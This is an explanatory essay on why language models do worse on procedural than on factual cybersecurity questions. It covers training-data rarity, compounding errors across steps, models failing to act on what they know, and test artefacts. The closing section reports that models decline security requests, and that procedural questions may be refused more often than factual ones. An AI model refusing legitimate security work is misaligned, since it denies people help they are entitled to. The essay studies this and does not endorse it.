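θ stands for the model's parameters, *L*(*x*, θ) for its error in predicting document *x*, and *f*(θ) for the log-probability that it gives to its answer. The symbol ∇ means the rate of change as the parameters change. *H* describes how the error over the whole training text curves around the current parameters. The right-hand part, −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*x*, θ), estimates how the parameters would shift if the document counted slightly more in training. Multiplying by ∇*f*(θ) gives the effect of that shift on the answer. A large positive result means that the document made the answer more likely.

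Ruis and colleagues calculated this for five million documents and ranked them for each question. Different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the factual questions, but for only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

The mathematical answers depended on many documents, each of which usually had less influence. Documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with others, even though the numbers were different. Many of them demonstrated the method. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included at least one that explained how to calculate a slope, as a formula or as code. The researchers mostly didn't find the same overlap for questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no calculation, so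 similar wording alone doesn't explain the result.

The five million documents are only a small sample of the models' training data, so the most important documents for mathematics could be missing. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to some of the arithmetic steps, but the documents with those answers didn't rank near the top. Their study was also limited to simple mathematics that the models could already do fairly reliably, and it left out the later stage of training on example answers.

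### General methods and arbitrary commands

Ruis and colleagues' result conflicts with the rarity argument only if all procedures are alike. The slope between any two points is the difference in height divided by the horizontal distance. Textbooks and programs repeat this calculation many times with different numbers, and each repetition helps a model learn a method it can apply to problems it hasn't seen.

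By contrast, a model can't work out from general knowledge of certificates that Certbot's setting for running a command after a successful renewal is called `--deploy-hook` and not, say, `--after-renewal`. The developers chose the name, so the model has to learn it from text that states it, as it would a poet's birthplace. Test authors would call a question about this setting procedural, but the answer would probably depend on a few particular documents, as the factual answers did.

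Most administrative tasks combine the two. A model can work out that the reload comes after the renewal if it knows that running programs often keep using the files they opened at the start, but it can't work out the name of the setting. So with an unfamiliar tool, a model should tend to get the plan right and the details wrong. This fits the KaliBench results, where models had more trouble with settings than with the choice of tool. Ruis and colleagues didn't trace any answers about commands, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

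Items should be hard for a model when they are both arbitrary and rare, because being arbitrary isn't enough. The number 404 for a missing web page is as arbitrary as any setting, but countless pages mention it. In CSEBenchmark, models scored about as well on facts as on concepts, although reasoning can often lead to a concept but hardly ever to a status code.

### Sorting the security results by rarity

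To separate rarity from the kind of knowledge, one needs results for common and rare material of both kinds. GPT-5 took tests that roughly fill all four places:

| | Declarative | Procedural |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | General security knowledge (RedSage-Bench): 89%<br>Industrial security concepts (Fortinet exam): 88% | Ordinary command-line tools (RedSage-Bench): 91% |
| **Rare** | The ISA/IEC 62443 standard: 70% | Specialist tools from Kali Linux (RedSage-Bench): 83%<br>Configuring Fortinet products: 53% |

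The top row shows no procedural gap. In the left-hand column, the score falls by almost 20 points even though both kinds of question are declarative, so rarity seems to matter even when no procedure is involved.

It is less clear whether procedures add any difficulty beyond their rarity. GPT-5 scored 17 points lower on questions about Fortinet's products than on those about the standard, with a 95% margin of about 15 points. But it scored higher on Kali Linux tools than on the standard. These questions come from different tests, and the Fortinet ones may be harder. The division into common and rare is also a judgement. Researchers could instead count the documents in an open training collection that mention both a tool and the setting in question, much as Kandpal and colleagues did for Dante and Florence.

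The results from CSEBenchmark mostly fit the table. The everyday commands that models handled well belong in the top right, and most of the specialist tools they handled badly belong in the bottom right. SQL and common Windows commands don't fit, because people write about them constantly and every model still did badly on them. Some common declarative topics are also exceptions. No model reached 80% on peer-to-peer networking, in which computers exchange data directly with one another. However, a typical factual topic has only about five questions, so failing two is enough to fall below 80%.

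In *CyberCertBench*, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 26 points higher than the 8-billion version on the Cisco exams and 16 points higher on industrial security concepts, but only 12 points higher on Fortinet's products and 8 on the standard. The last two gains may be smaller because the training text contained too little about those subjects for extra size to help much. With so few questions, though, the exact differences aren't reliable.

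Rare declarative knowledge is the least tested of the four. The table's only evidence for it is a small set of questions about a single standard, some of them close to procedural. Asking declarative and procedural questions about the same obscure tools would be more useful. For a forensics program, the declarative question might be which file formats it can read, and the procedural one how to export a file from it. Tests of common procedures include many more questions, but they don't separate general methods from arbitrary commands, so a high score could come from knowing either.

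### Commands that change between versions

Commands may also be harder because they change. Certbot's old 30-day renewal rule, for example, spread through tutorials and forum answers for years before version 4.0.0 replaced it. A model may give the wrong answer precisely because it was trained on plenty of text about Certbot. The reasons certificates expire, by contrast, have changed little.

Facts can go out of date too, as the limit on certificate lifetimes did. Version changes can widen the procedural gap only if procedures change more often than facts and concepts. Software procedures probably do, but the evidence that this affects the scores is weak.

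Some results suggest that outdated knowledge contributes to the procedural gap. Wang and colleagues list telling system versions apart among the weaknesses of DeepSeek-V3. Outdated official answers in the Fortinet exam set would also be evidence, if they are what held the newer models back. However, Wang and colleagues report that training data ends in February 2023 for Qwen-2.5-72B and in December 2023 for Llama-3.1-70B. If outdated knowledge were a major cause, Qwen should have the larger procedural gap, but its gap was 14 points and Llama's was 18. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only mild evidence against the idea.

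*What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) also makes a simple version of the idea less likely. It measures how unevenly a piece of knowledge appears across years of web text. By the end of training, models did better on the uneven items than on the even ones in 34 of 36 comparisons, by an average of 7.3 points after correcting for guessing. So models don't generally have trouble with knowledge that appears more in some years than in others. But changes in how often people write about a subject are different from changes in a setting's correct value. Separate scores for questions whose answers have changed between versions would be a fairly easy way to find out how much the second kind of change matters, but neither CSEBenchmark nor *CyberCertBench* reports them.

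### Practice that nobody writes down

Some procedures may be missing from the training text. A company may have private instructions on which servers to reload after a renewal and whom to call if one fails, but a model's developers can't use them. *CyberCertBench* similarly says that web text includes relatively little proprietary documentation. Other practices aren't written down at all. An experienced administrator may notice that a log has suspiciously few entries without being able to explain what made it suspicious. This is tacit knowledge in the popular sense of the term.

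Unwritten practice can't directly explain the gap in CSEBenchmark, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote the questions from published documentation. The same is largely true of exam questions, because examiners need a written answer to mark against. Unwritten practice could still have an indirect effect. People who use a specialist tool every day may see no reason to explain it to anyone, so the tool may have a manual but not the blog posts and forum answers that would make the manual's contents easier for a model to recall.

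Hands-on tests are different because a task can depend on judgement that nobody has put into words, such as how long to keep searching a log that seems clean. Poor judgement of this kind may partly explain why GPT-5 found so little in Simbian's logs. Besides reading, a model could learn such judgement from its own failures while training on tasks with checkable results. That may be one reason the newest models have improved so quickly on long exercises, but testing this would require comparing the same model before and after such training.

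## Procedures are chains of steps, and a model may not act on what it knows

Suppose a model knows security facts and the steps of a certificate renewal equally well, and gets 95% of each right. If the renewal has five steps, the model will get all of them right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A test comparing single facts with whole procedures would show a gap of 18 points, even though the model has no weakness in procedural knowledge.

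A model may also know the right step and take a different one. Both problems can affect procedures that training text covers well, so rarity isn't the only possible explanation for the gap.

### How errors add up

If every step succeeds with probability *p*, a procedure of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Setting this equal to one half and solving for *n* gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

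*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

| Success per step | Chance of completing 10 steps | Steps at which success falls to one half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | about 7 |
| 95% | 60% | about 14 |
| 99% | 90% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | about 693 |

When *p* is close to 1, the formula is approximately 0.693/(1 − *p*), so a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can handle procedures about ten times as long. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this relationship to explain how the length of tasks models can do may grow exponentially while their accuracy on single steps rises only slowly towards 100%.

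The formula is correct only if all steps are equally hard, they succeed or fail independently, and the model never corrects a mistake. Real procedures meet none of these conditions. In a renewal, finding the right Certbot setting may be much harder than everything else, in which case adding a few easy steps hardly changes the chance of success. Mistakes also tend to cluster, because a model that has misunderstood the server's set-up will get several steps wrong. Suppose half of all runs go perfectly and the other half have a 98% chance of success at each step. The first step then succeeds 99% of the time, and 62% of runs get through 69 steps, compared with the 50% that the formula gives for a 99% success rate at each step.

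Correction can make an even bigger difference. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and corrects nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected mistake, and the length of procedure it completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. An agent that forgets to reload Nginx can check which certificate visitors get, see that it's the old one, and reload the server. But it has to think of checking, and it can't undo every mistake.

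### Giving the model the knowledge and the plan

A model can fail a long task because it doesn't know how to do a step, chooses the wrong steps, or makes a mistake while carrying out a good plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated mistakes of the third kind by giving models the knowledge and the plan they needed.

Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the right answers to "apple" and then "chair" are 12 and −18. The model is given the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the words), so it only has to carry out the plan.

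The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model's chance would fall to 50% only after about 69 turns. Larger models got through many more turns than smaller ones, although they had no more knowledge of the task.

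Reasoning made a huge difference. In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, none of the models they tried managed more than six words, including the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. With reasoning, the results were:

| Model (2025) | Longest list at 80% accuracy |
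|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected mistake in 10,000 steps. But the formula fits this test only loosely, because a model can add a list in any order and check its work before answering.

This is good evidence that a model can fail at a long procedure without lacking any knowledge of it, but it doesn't show how often that happens in real administration. A server often returns an error message when something goes wrong, while a wrong running total looks like any other number. An early mistake also makes every later total wrong, so the researchers' main measure doesn't credit a model for recovering.

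### Errors that lead to more errors

The models got worse at single turns as the task went on, so mistakes accumulated faster than predicted by the formula, which assumes constant accuracy per turn. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with a perfect history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text was part of the problem. The models also did worse the more wrong answers the history contained, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. This makes some sense, because developers train models to continue a text in a likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another. Increasing model size largely fixed the problem with length but not the one with mistakes.

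Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They seemed to work out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Telling models to recheck their totals helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks filled up the available text and accuracy then collapsed. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly. Showing the model only the most recent turns worked well, but many real tasks depend on much earlier events.

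Reasoning may not always stop earlier mistakes from leading to new ones. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models failed attempts at reasoning problems before asking for a new solution. Performance fell by 10–20%, and the new solutions tended to repeat the structure of the old mistakes. The effect persisted even when the models were told that the attempts were wrong, or correctly identified them as wrong themselves. The two results are compatible because a wrong solution suggests a whole approach to the problem, while a wrong total has little bearing on how to add the next number.

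This effect is harder to measure in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed agent runs from three benchmarks and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. These percentages depend on what the reader counts as a resemblance, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to do. A security agent that keeps contacting the wrong machine could be doing so for either reason.

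### Longer chains in 2026

A model can now complete a surprisingly long chain under the right conditions. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a digital fingerprint of a text, through 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier ones. In the main version, ordinary programs did the arithmetic, while the model chose the calls and carried four large numbers from one to the next. At 99% accuracy per call, the formula gives a success rate of about 14%. Through one provider, the model got the right fingerprint in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one, or 62%.

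That figure leaves out 71 runs that never produced an answer. Counting them all as failures would lower the success rate to 20%, but this is too harsh because the researchers aborted some of them during development. The true rate is therefore quite uncertain.

Seven long runs jumped from round 39 to round 48, and all seven failed. Independent mistakes wouldn't keep happening in the same place. The success rate also fell sharply when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its input. Moving that reasoning to another part of the input didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. So the same model can do well or badly at a long procedure depending on the software around it.

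*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) also separates losing one's place from failing at a step. It uses the same sizes of Qwen3 models as Sinha and colleagues did, and has them update a written counter at every step. Extra blocks of text harmed the counter far more than the processing of each item. An agent renewing certificates on 50 servers could similarly do every renewal correctly but skip a server after reading a long error message.

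The model can get around this by writing the procedure as a program and letting a computer run it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests this for models that can state a correct algorithm but can't carry it out. A short script can renew 50 certificates without losing count. But if something unexpected happens on server 31, the model may have to take over again.

Dividing a task into steps can help when a program can't do the work. *LEAD* (2026) gave OpenAI's o4-mini the strategy for a puzzle in which checkers have to swap sides. The model solved puzzles up to size 11 when the solution was split into isolated steps, and up to size 13 when it could also look a few moves ahead to catch errors.

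### Whether agents fail at a steady rate

Several researchers have used test results to examine whether real agents behave as the formula assumes. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would take to do the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom, which would suggest that agents aren't very good at recovering from mistakes. Ord changed position in 2026, after further analyses showed that the failure rate per minute fell as tasks got longer.

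*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that such data can't settle the question. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and an agent fails early on the hard ones. The runs still going later are mostly on easier tasks, so the average failure rate falls even if it stays constant within each task. Measuring how the failure rate changes within a task requires running the same task many times. This objection seems right, and it applies to any attempt to use a graph of success against task length to infer how well an agent recovers from errors.

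*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that failures become more frequent as a run goes on, the opposite of Ord's later view. Self-conditioning would produce this increase, while good error correction could produce a decrease. The pattern may vary by agent and task.

### Calculating the right answer and choosing another

The second explanation is that models fail to act on what they know, which researchers often call the knowing-doing gap. The best-known measurement comes from *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), which tested Gemma2 27B, a 2024 model, in a game with several buttons. Each button gives random rewards around a hidden average, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible.

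A standard rule for this game scores each button by combining its average payout so far with a bonus for rarely tried buttons, and the player presses the button with the highest score. The researchers told the model to write out the rule, calculate the scores and act on them. The model calculated the right button 87% of the time. But when its calculation was right, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%.

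These errors all happened when the highest score belonged to a button the model had never tried, because pressing the best button tried so far is otherwise correct. So the model mostly failed by avoiding unfamiliar buttons rather than by ignoring its calculations at random. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as the standard rule.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the smaller Gemma2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, by rewarding reasoning that led to high payouts. Both earned more afterwards. The 2-billion model tried 12% more of the buttons, and its average result at noughts and crosses against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win every time. The models acted better, but these results don't directly measure how often a correct calculation leads to the right choice.

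*PaperGuide* (2026) measures this more directly, with a similar game of three buttons. Before extra training, Qwen2.5-7B pressed the right button in 41.6% of the cases where its reasoning was correct. A version trained to read research papers did so in 50.3%. Random pressing would be right a third of the time, so a large gap remained between reasoning correctly and acting on it. But the models reasoned correctly in only 13.7% and 16.5% of cases, so they failed mostly because they didn't know what to do.

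A model may also state a fact correctly when asked but fail to use it elsewhere. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) gives models a record showing that a source always reports the opposite of the truth. When Qwen models had correctly said the source was lying, a separate prompt asked them which of two new options would pay. They chose the one the source recommended more than 80% of the time. The second prompt didn't include their earlier verdict, so they might have done better if required to state it first.

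### Finding the point where action goes wrong

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, looked for exactly where a model fails in simulated poker. Before acting, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed for a call to be worthwhile, the rule for choosing an action, and its decision.

The models' actions almost always matched their decisions. The two differed 0.7% of the time for Haiku, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. A cruder method, in which the decision was inferred from phrases in the reasoning, had given rates of 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini. Most of that apparent gap came from sentences that mention more than one action, such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger".

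The real errors came earlier, when the model applied its rule to reach a decision. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed only 16.7%. Under its own rule it should have raised, but it decided to call because it considered the hand "marginal". It misapplied its rule in about 11% of decisions, nearly always by being too cautious. In a separate run, telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate from 13.9% to 6.8%. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied its rule in only about 3% of decisions.

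So at least in poker, "knowing but not doing" is mostly a failure to draw the right conclusion from a rule. Ryle's pupil, who accepted the premises but couldn't see that the conclusion followed, had a similar problem. The button game fits this too, since both models had a consistent preference that overrode the rule. The differences between models suggest that this failure isn't a fixed property of language models.

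### Hazards that a model seems to recognise internally

Other researchers look for knowledge inside the model instead of in its reasoning. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 short medical cases. Physicians had judged that 144 of them involved a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and the model's replies flagged 65 of those 144 (45.1%). The researchers also trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to tell hazardous cases from harmless ones using the numbers inside the model, and it reached an AUROC of 98.2%. They conclude that a 53-point gap separates what the model knows from what it does.

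AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A classifier gives each case a score and flags those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hazards but raises more false alarms, and the curve shows this trade-off at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

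One therefore can't subtract a detection rate from an AUROC. A classifier that ranks every hazard above every non-hazard has an AUROC of 100%, but it may flag only 45% of the hazards if its threshold is too high. A high threshold could in principle explain the entire 53-point gap, without any failure to act on knowledge.

Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The best probe classified about 96% of the 400 cases correctly, and the model's replies were right on 281 of them, or 70%, a gap of about 26 points. A better reading of the replies would probably shrink the gap further, because the researchers' search for phrases such as "call your doctor" missed advice like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined search raised the share of hazards flagged from 45.1% to 72.9%.

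It's also doubtful that the probe measures medical knowledge. It already had an AUROC of 96% at the first of the model's 28 layers, before the model had done much processing, so it may have relied largely on word choice. Physicians invented 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished invented cases from real messages would have an AUROC of about 83%. The probe did better than that, but some of its success could come from differences in writing style.

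If the model used the information that the probe found, changing that information should change the model's replies. Basu and colleagues tried three ways of changing it in Qwen. The most successful corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had detected, while another had no effect. They take this as evidence that it's hard to turn a model's knowledge into action. The results would fit equally well if the model never used that information.

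In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model gpt-oss-20b moved around a small grid to fetch a key and open a door. A probe could read from the model's internal numbers whether it had the key, yet the model often moved badly. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into the wall anyway. Reasoning brought its moves closer to those the decoded information supported, even though that information became less precise. But editing the internal numbers gave little control over the moves, and Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

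### Naming the right treatment without choosing it

The other clinical study, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested nine newer models, mostly from December 2025 to April 2026, on 2,005 decisions about cancer care. A program compared each answer with treatment guidelines or with the treatment in a published case. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned the right next step but the final decision didn't match it.

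Qwen 3.6-Plus had the highest rate, 9.1%. It got about 31% of all items right, so this pattern accounts for roughly one in eight of its failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest rate, and the pattern accounts for about one in 27 of its failures. Failures in which the model never named the right step were far more common.

Even these figures may be too high an estimate of what the model knows. Zhang and colleagues say the pattern was common when the guidelines allowed two or three treatments. In those cases, the model would list them and ask for more information instead of choosing one. A model that lists three treatments has mentioned the right one, but it may not know which one that is. The oncologists who checked the program's work judged its verdicts on the answers, but weren't asked whether the reasoning showed that the model knew the right step.

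A smaller gap isn't necessarily better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap because it committed to an action more readily, and the action was often wrong. It acted unsafely or too early on 20.9% of the guideline items, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the seven more cautious models.

Separating failures of judgement from failures of action requires knowing how well an agent could have done with the information it had. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) compares the agent in a simulated stock-keeping task with an ideal player that sees only what the agent sees. Comparing it with a player that could also see hidden facts would make the agent look worse at acting than it is.

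### How much of the procedural gap these explanations cover

Accumulating errors could explain low scores on tests where the model writes out or carries out a whole procedure. Errors can also accumulate within a single command. If a command has four parts and a model gets each right 80% of the time, it will get 41% of whole commands right. This may be one reason for the low scores in KaliBench, where one wrong setting makes a command wrong.

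Chains of steps explain very little about results on multiple-choice questions, because picking "reload the web server" from four options is one step. CSEBenchmark requires 20 right answers, so probabilities multiply, but they do so for facts and procedures alike. A model could make several small inferences before choosing an option, but if that were the main problem, reasoning at length should have helped DeepSeek-R1 much more than it seems to have.

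A failure to act on knowledge doesn't explain wrong answers to multiple-choice questions well either, since choosing an option is the only action. Judging by the poker results, a model will rarely settle on one option and then write down another. It could still state a rule correctly and misapply it to the scenario in the question, as Haiku did with its poker hands. CSEBenchmark's procedural questions are more likely than its factual ones to include a scenario, so such mistakes may account for some of GPT-4o's 13-point gap, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

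Both explanations are more plausible for the hands-on results, but the newest models show that neither problem puts a fixed limit on performance. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in all 12 of its runs, which lasted many hours. It must either make very few serious mistakes or repair most of them. Counting the mistakes in each run, and how many the model corrected, would show which.

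## Gaps produced by the test itself or by refusals

The gap could also come from the questions, if the procedural ones are harder for people too. Refusals could also cause it, because a model that could answer correctly but refuses usually gets the same mark as one that couldn't.

### Questions that are harder for everyone

The obvious check is to give people the same questions, but neither CSEBenchmark nor *CyberCertBench* has published human scores. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Knowledge with Cisco Certificates* (Keppler, Kunz and colleagues) compared models from 2024 with an assumed pass mark of 80%. CAIBench's difficulty grades describe the people an exercise should suit, not how many of them solve it.

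Exam researchers separate hard questions from weak test-takers with item response theory. It takes a table of right and wrong answers and estimates both how able each test-taker is and how hard each item is. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) sets out the simplest version, the Rasch model. A test-taker with ability θ answers an item of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

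*P* = σ(θ − *b*) = 1/(1 + e^(*b* − θ))

A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, which rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher. More elaborate versions also estimate each item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Researchers can use such a scale to test whether a language model fails procedural items more often than their difficulty predicts.

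That only works if the difficulties come from people's answers. If they come from models' answers, the items that models fail are hard by definition, and the estimates hide any weakness specific to models. The two kinds of difficulty can differ a lot. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of maths questions from the answers of 35 models and found a rank correlation of only 0.34 with people's difficulty ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) also notes that human difficulty labels mainly reflect what people find hard. Estimates from models can also be much less precise because they draw on fewer test-takers. CSEBenchmark has results for 12 models, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have tens or hundreds of models, whereas human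 testing has large samples of people.

A fair comparison would use people who score the same as a model on declarative questions, then compare their procedural scores with the model's. Suppose they get 95% of the declarative questions right, as GPT-4o did. If they also match its score of about 82% on the procedural questions, those questions are harder, and GPT-4o has no special weakness. If they get 92%, most of the gap is specific to the model. They could also do worse than GPT-4o, since few people know both SQL and the forensics program Autopsy, and procedures would then be a relative strength of the model.

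If people took the same test, the result would depend heavily on who they were. An administrator who uses Wireshark every day might find questions about it easier than questions about encryption theory, while a student who has only read about Wireshark might have a larger gap between factual and procedural questions than any model. Asking a person the same question 20 times would make little sense, so the comparison should use the models' scores for single answers.

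Such a comparison wouldn't need all 11,050 questions. If 200 declarative and 200 procedural questions were each answered once, with scores close to GPT-4o's, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be about 6 points, small enough to distinguish a 13-point gap from none. Answering them would take about 23 hours at three and a half minutes per question, the pace of CSEBenchmark's human checkers. Testing enough people to account for differences between them would take several times as long, but still far less than the 672 hours that Wang and colleagues report for checking the benchmark's questions.

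### Percentage points and odds

In CSEBenchmark, stronger models have smaller gaps. The gap is 35.8 points for Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest model, and 13.0 for GPT-4o. Whether the gap closes as models grow depends on how one measures it.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-4o got 94.85% of the declarative questions right, so its odds were 94.85/5.15, or about 18.4. On procedural questions they were 81.83/18.17, or 4.5. The first figure is 4.1 times the second, which is called an odds ratio of 4.1. For Llama-3.2-3B, the odds were 78.86/21.14, or 3.73, and 43.09/56.91, or 0.76, so the ratio is 4.9. (If one compares procedural questions with factual ones only, Llama's gap is 37 points and its odds ratio 5.3, while GPT-4o's figures hardly change.)

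| Measure of the gap | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative score minus procedural score | 35.8 points | 13.0 points |
| Declarative odds divided by procedural odds | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Procedural failure rate divided by declarative failure rate | 2.7 | 3.5 |

GPT-4o's gap is much smaller in percentage points, slightly smaller as an odds ratio, and larger as a ratio of failure rates. Across all 12 models, the gaps range from 12.9 to 35.8 percentage points, but the odds ratios range only from 3.8 to 4.9.

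The Rasch model predicts this pattern if procedural questions are harder by the same amount for every language model. It gives the odds of success as e^(θ − *b*), where θ is the language model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, so adding 1.4 to the difficulty divides the odds by about 4.1 whatever the ability. Llama scored 79% on declarative questions, which implies a procedural score of about 48%, and its actual score was 43%. Most of the difference between the two models' gaps therefore arises because the same increase in difficulty lowers a middling score much more than one near 100%.

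The similar odds ratios are good evidence against the idea that larger models have overcome a special weakness in procedures. But a weakness that all language models share equally would also produce similar odds ratios, so human scores would be needed to tell whether one exists. The calculation is rough because it treats all questions of one kind as equally hard and uses scores under the 20-answer rule.

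Percentage points are still useful to someone choosing a model because they show how many more wrong answers to expect. Failing 57 of 100 procedural questions is far worse than failing 18.

### Guessing and the format of the questions

With four options, blind guessing earns 25%, while an agent has practically no chance of guessing the hidden string in a capture-the-flag exercise. This inflates the gap between written and hands-on scores. If a model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer, and its score is *s*, the share it actually knows is

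*p* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75

In CAIBench, GPT-5 scored 70% on SecEval, a multiple-choice test, and 28% on the Cybench exercises. If every SecEval question has four options and one right answer, correcting for guessing lowers the SecEval score to 60%. This shrinks the gap from 42 points to 32, so guessing could account for about a quarter of the original gap.

Correcting for guessing widens the gap between two sets of four-option questions, because it multiplies every difference by 4/3. GPT-5's 5.6-point gap between general knowledge and Kali Linux tools in RedSage-Bench would become 7.5 points. CSEBenchmark needs no correction, because a model is unlikely to guess 20 answers in a row correctly.

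The correction for guessing fails when a model has partial knowledge. A model that can rule out two of the four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly between the other two. If the wrong options are easy to rule out in factual questions but not in procedural ones, this would create a gap in scores that the correction can't remove.

Some exams also mix question formats. A question that asks for two answers out of five has ten possible pairs, so a blind guess is right only 10% of the time. Keppler and colleagues found that a small model, Phi-3-vision, often gave one answer when told to choose two. Exact marking gives no credit for that, even if the one answer is right. They therefore also calculated a partial score, which gives half a mark for one of two right answers and subtracts marks for wrong ones. If procedural questions ask for several answers more often than factual ones do,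 exact marking alone could produce a gap.

The order of the answer options also affects scores. Keppler and colleagues shuffled the options five times, and Llama 3.1 405B passed the harder of two Cisco exams in only one of the five runs. Order can affect both factual and procedural questions, so it explains a gap between them only if it affects one kind more. It might affect procedural questions more if their options are commands that differ by a single setting. Publishing the scores for each order separately would show whether this happens.

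### Leaked questions and questions written by a model

A test's questions and answers may have been in a model's training text. Keppler and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing models' scores on Cisco exams with their scores on the computer security questions in MMLU, a widely used general test. Mistral Large 2, Qwen2 and the Phi-3 models did notably worse on the Cisco exams than on MMLU, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Llama 3.1 models did about equally well on both. Keppler and colleagues suggest that the first group may have learned the MMLU questions, though they avoid accusing any company of training on the test.

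The evidence for a leak is fairly weak. If the Cisco questions are harder, weaker models will lose more percentage points on them than stronger models even without a leak, as Llama-3.2-3B did on procedural questions. The Cisco questions also came from a public website, so they may have leaked too, though less widely.

Leaks would produce a procedural gap if more declarative questions than procedural ones had leaked into the models' training data. This is unlikely in CSEBenchmark, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote the questions for the test and ten of the 12 models have training data that ends in 2023 or earlier. Leaks also don't explain the low scores on configuring Fortinet's products well, since those questions came from public websites and any leak should have raised the scores. Leaks are a bigger concern for future results, because anyone can now download CSEBenchmark's questions.

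Keppler and colleagues also distrust questions written by models, because a model may mix what it reads in a textbook with things it makes up, and its questions may be too easy. GPT-4 wrote the 210 questions in the SecQA test from a textbook, and both GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 answered almost all of them correctly. If models write easy factual questions and harder procedural ones, a gap will appear regardless of what the tested models know. But GPT-5's scores on the two Fortinet exams show that a gap can also appear when no model wrote the questions.

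### How often models refuse security work

Developers train models to decline requests that could help someone attack a computer system, but these requests are often hard to identify. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private program for common weaknesses, which could come from the program's owner or an intruder. Instructions are usually more useful to an intruder than definitions, so one would expect models to refuse procedural questions more often than factual ones. Published refusal rates don't show whether they do, because researchers have sorted them by task or by model rather than by type of question.

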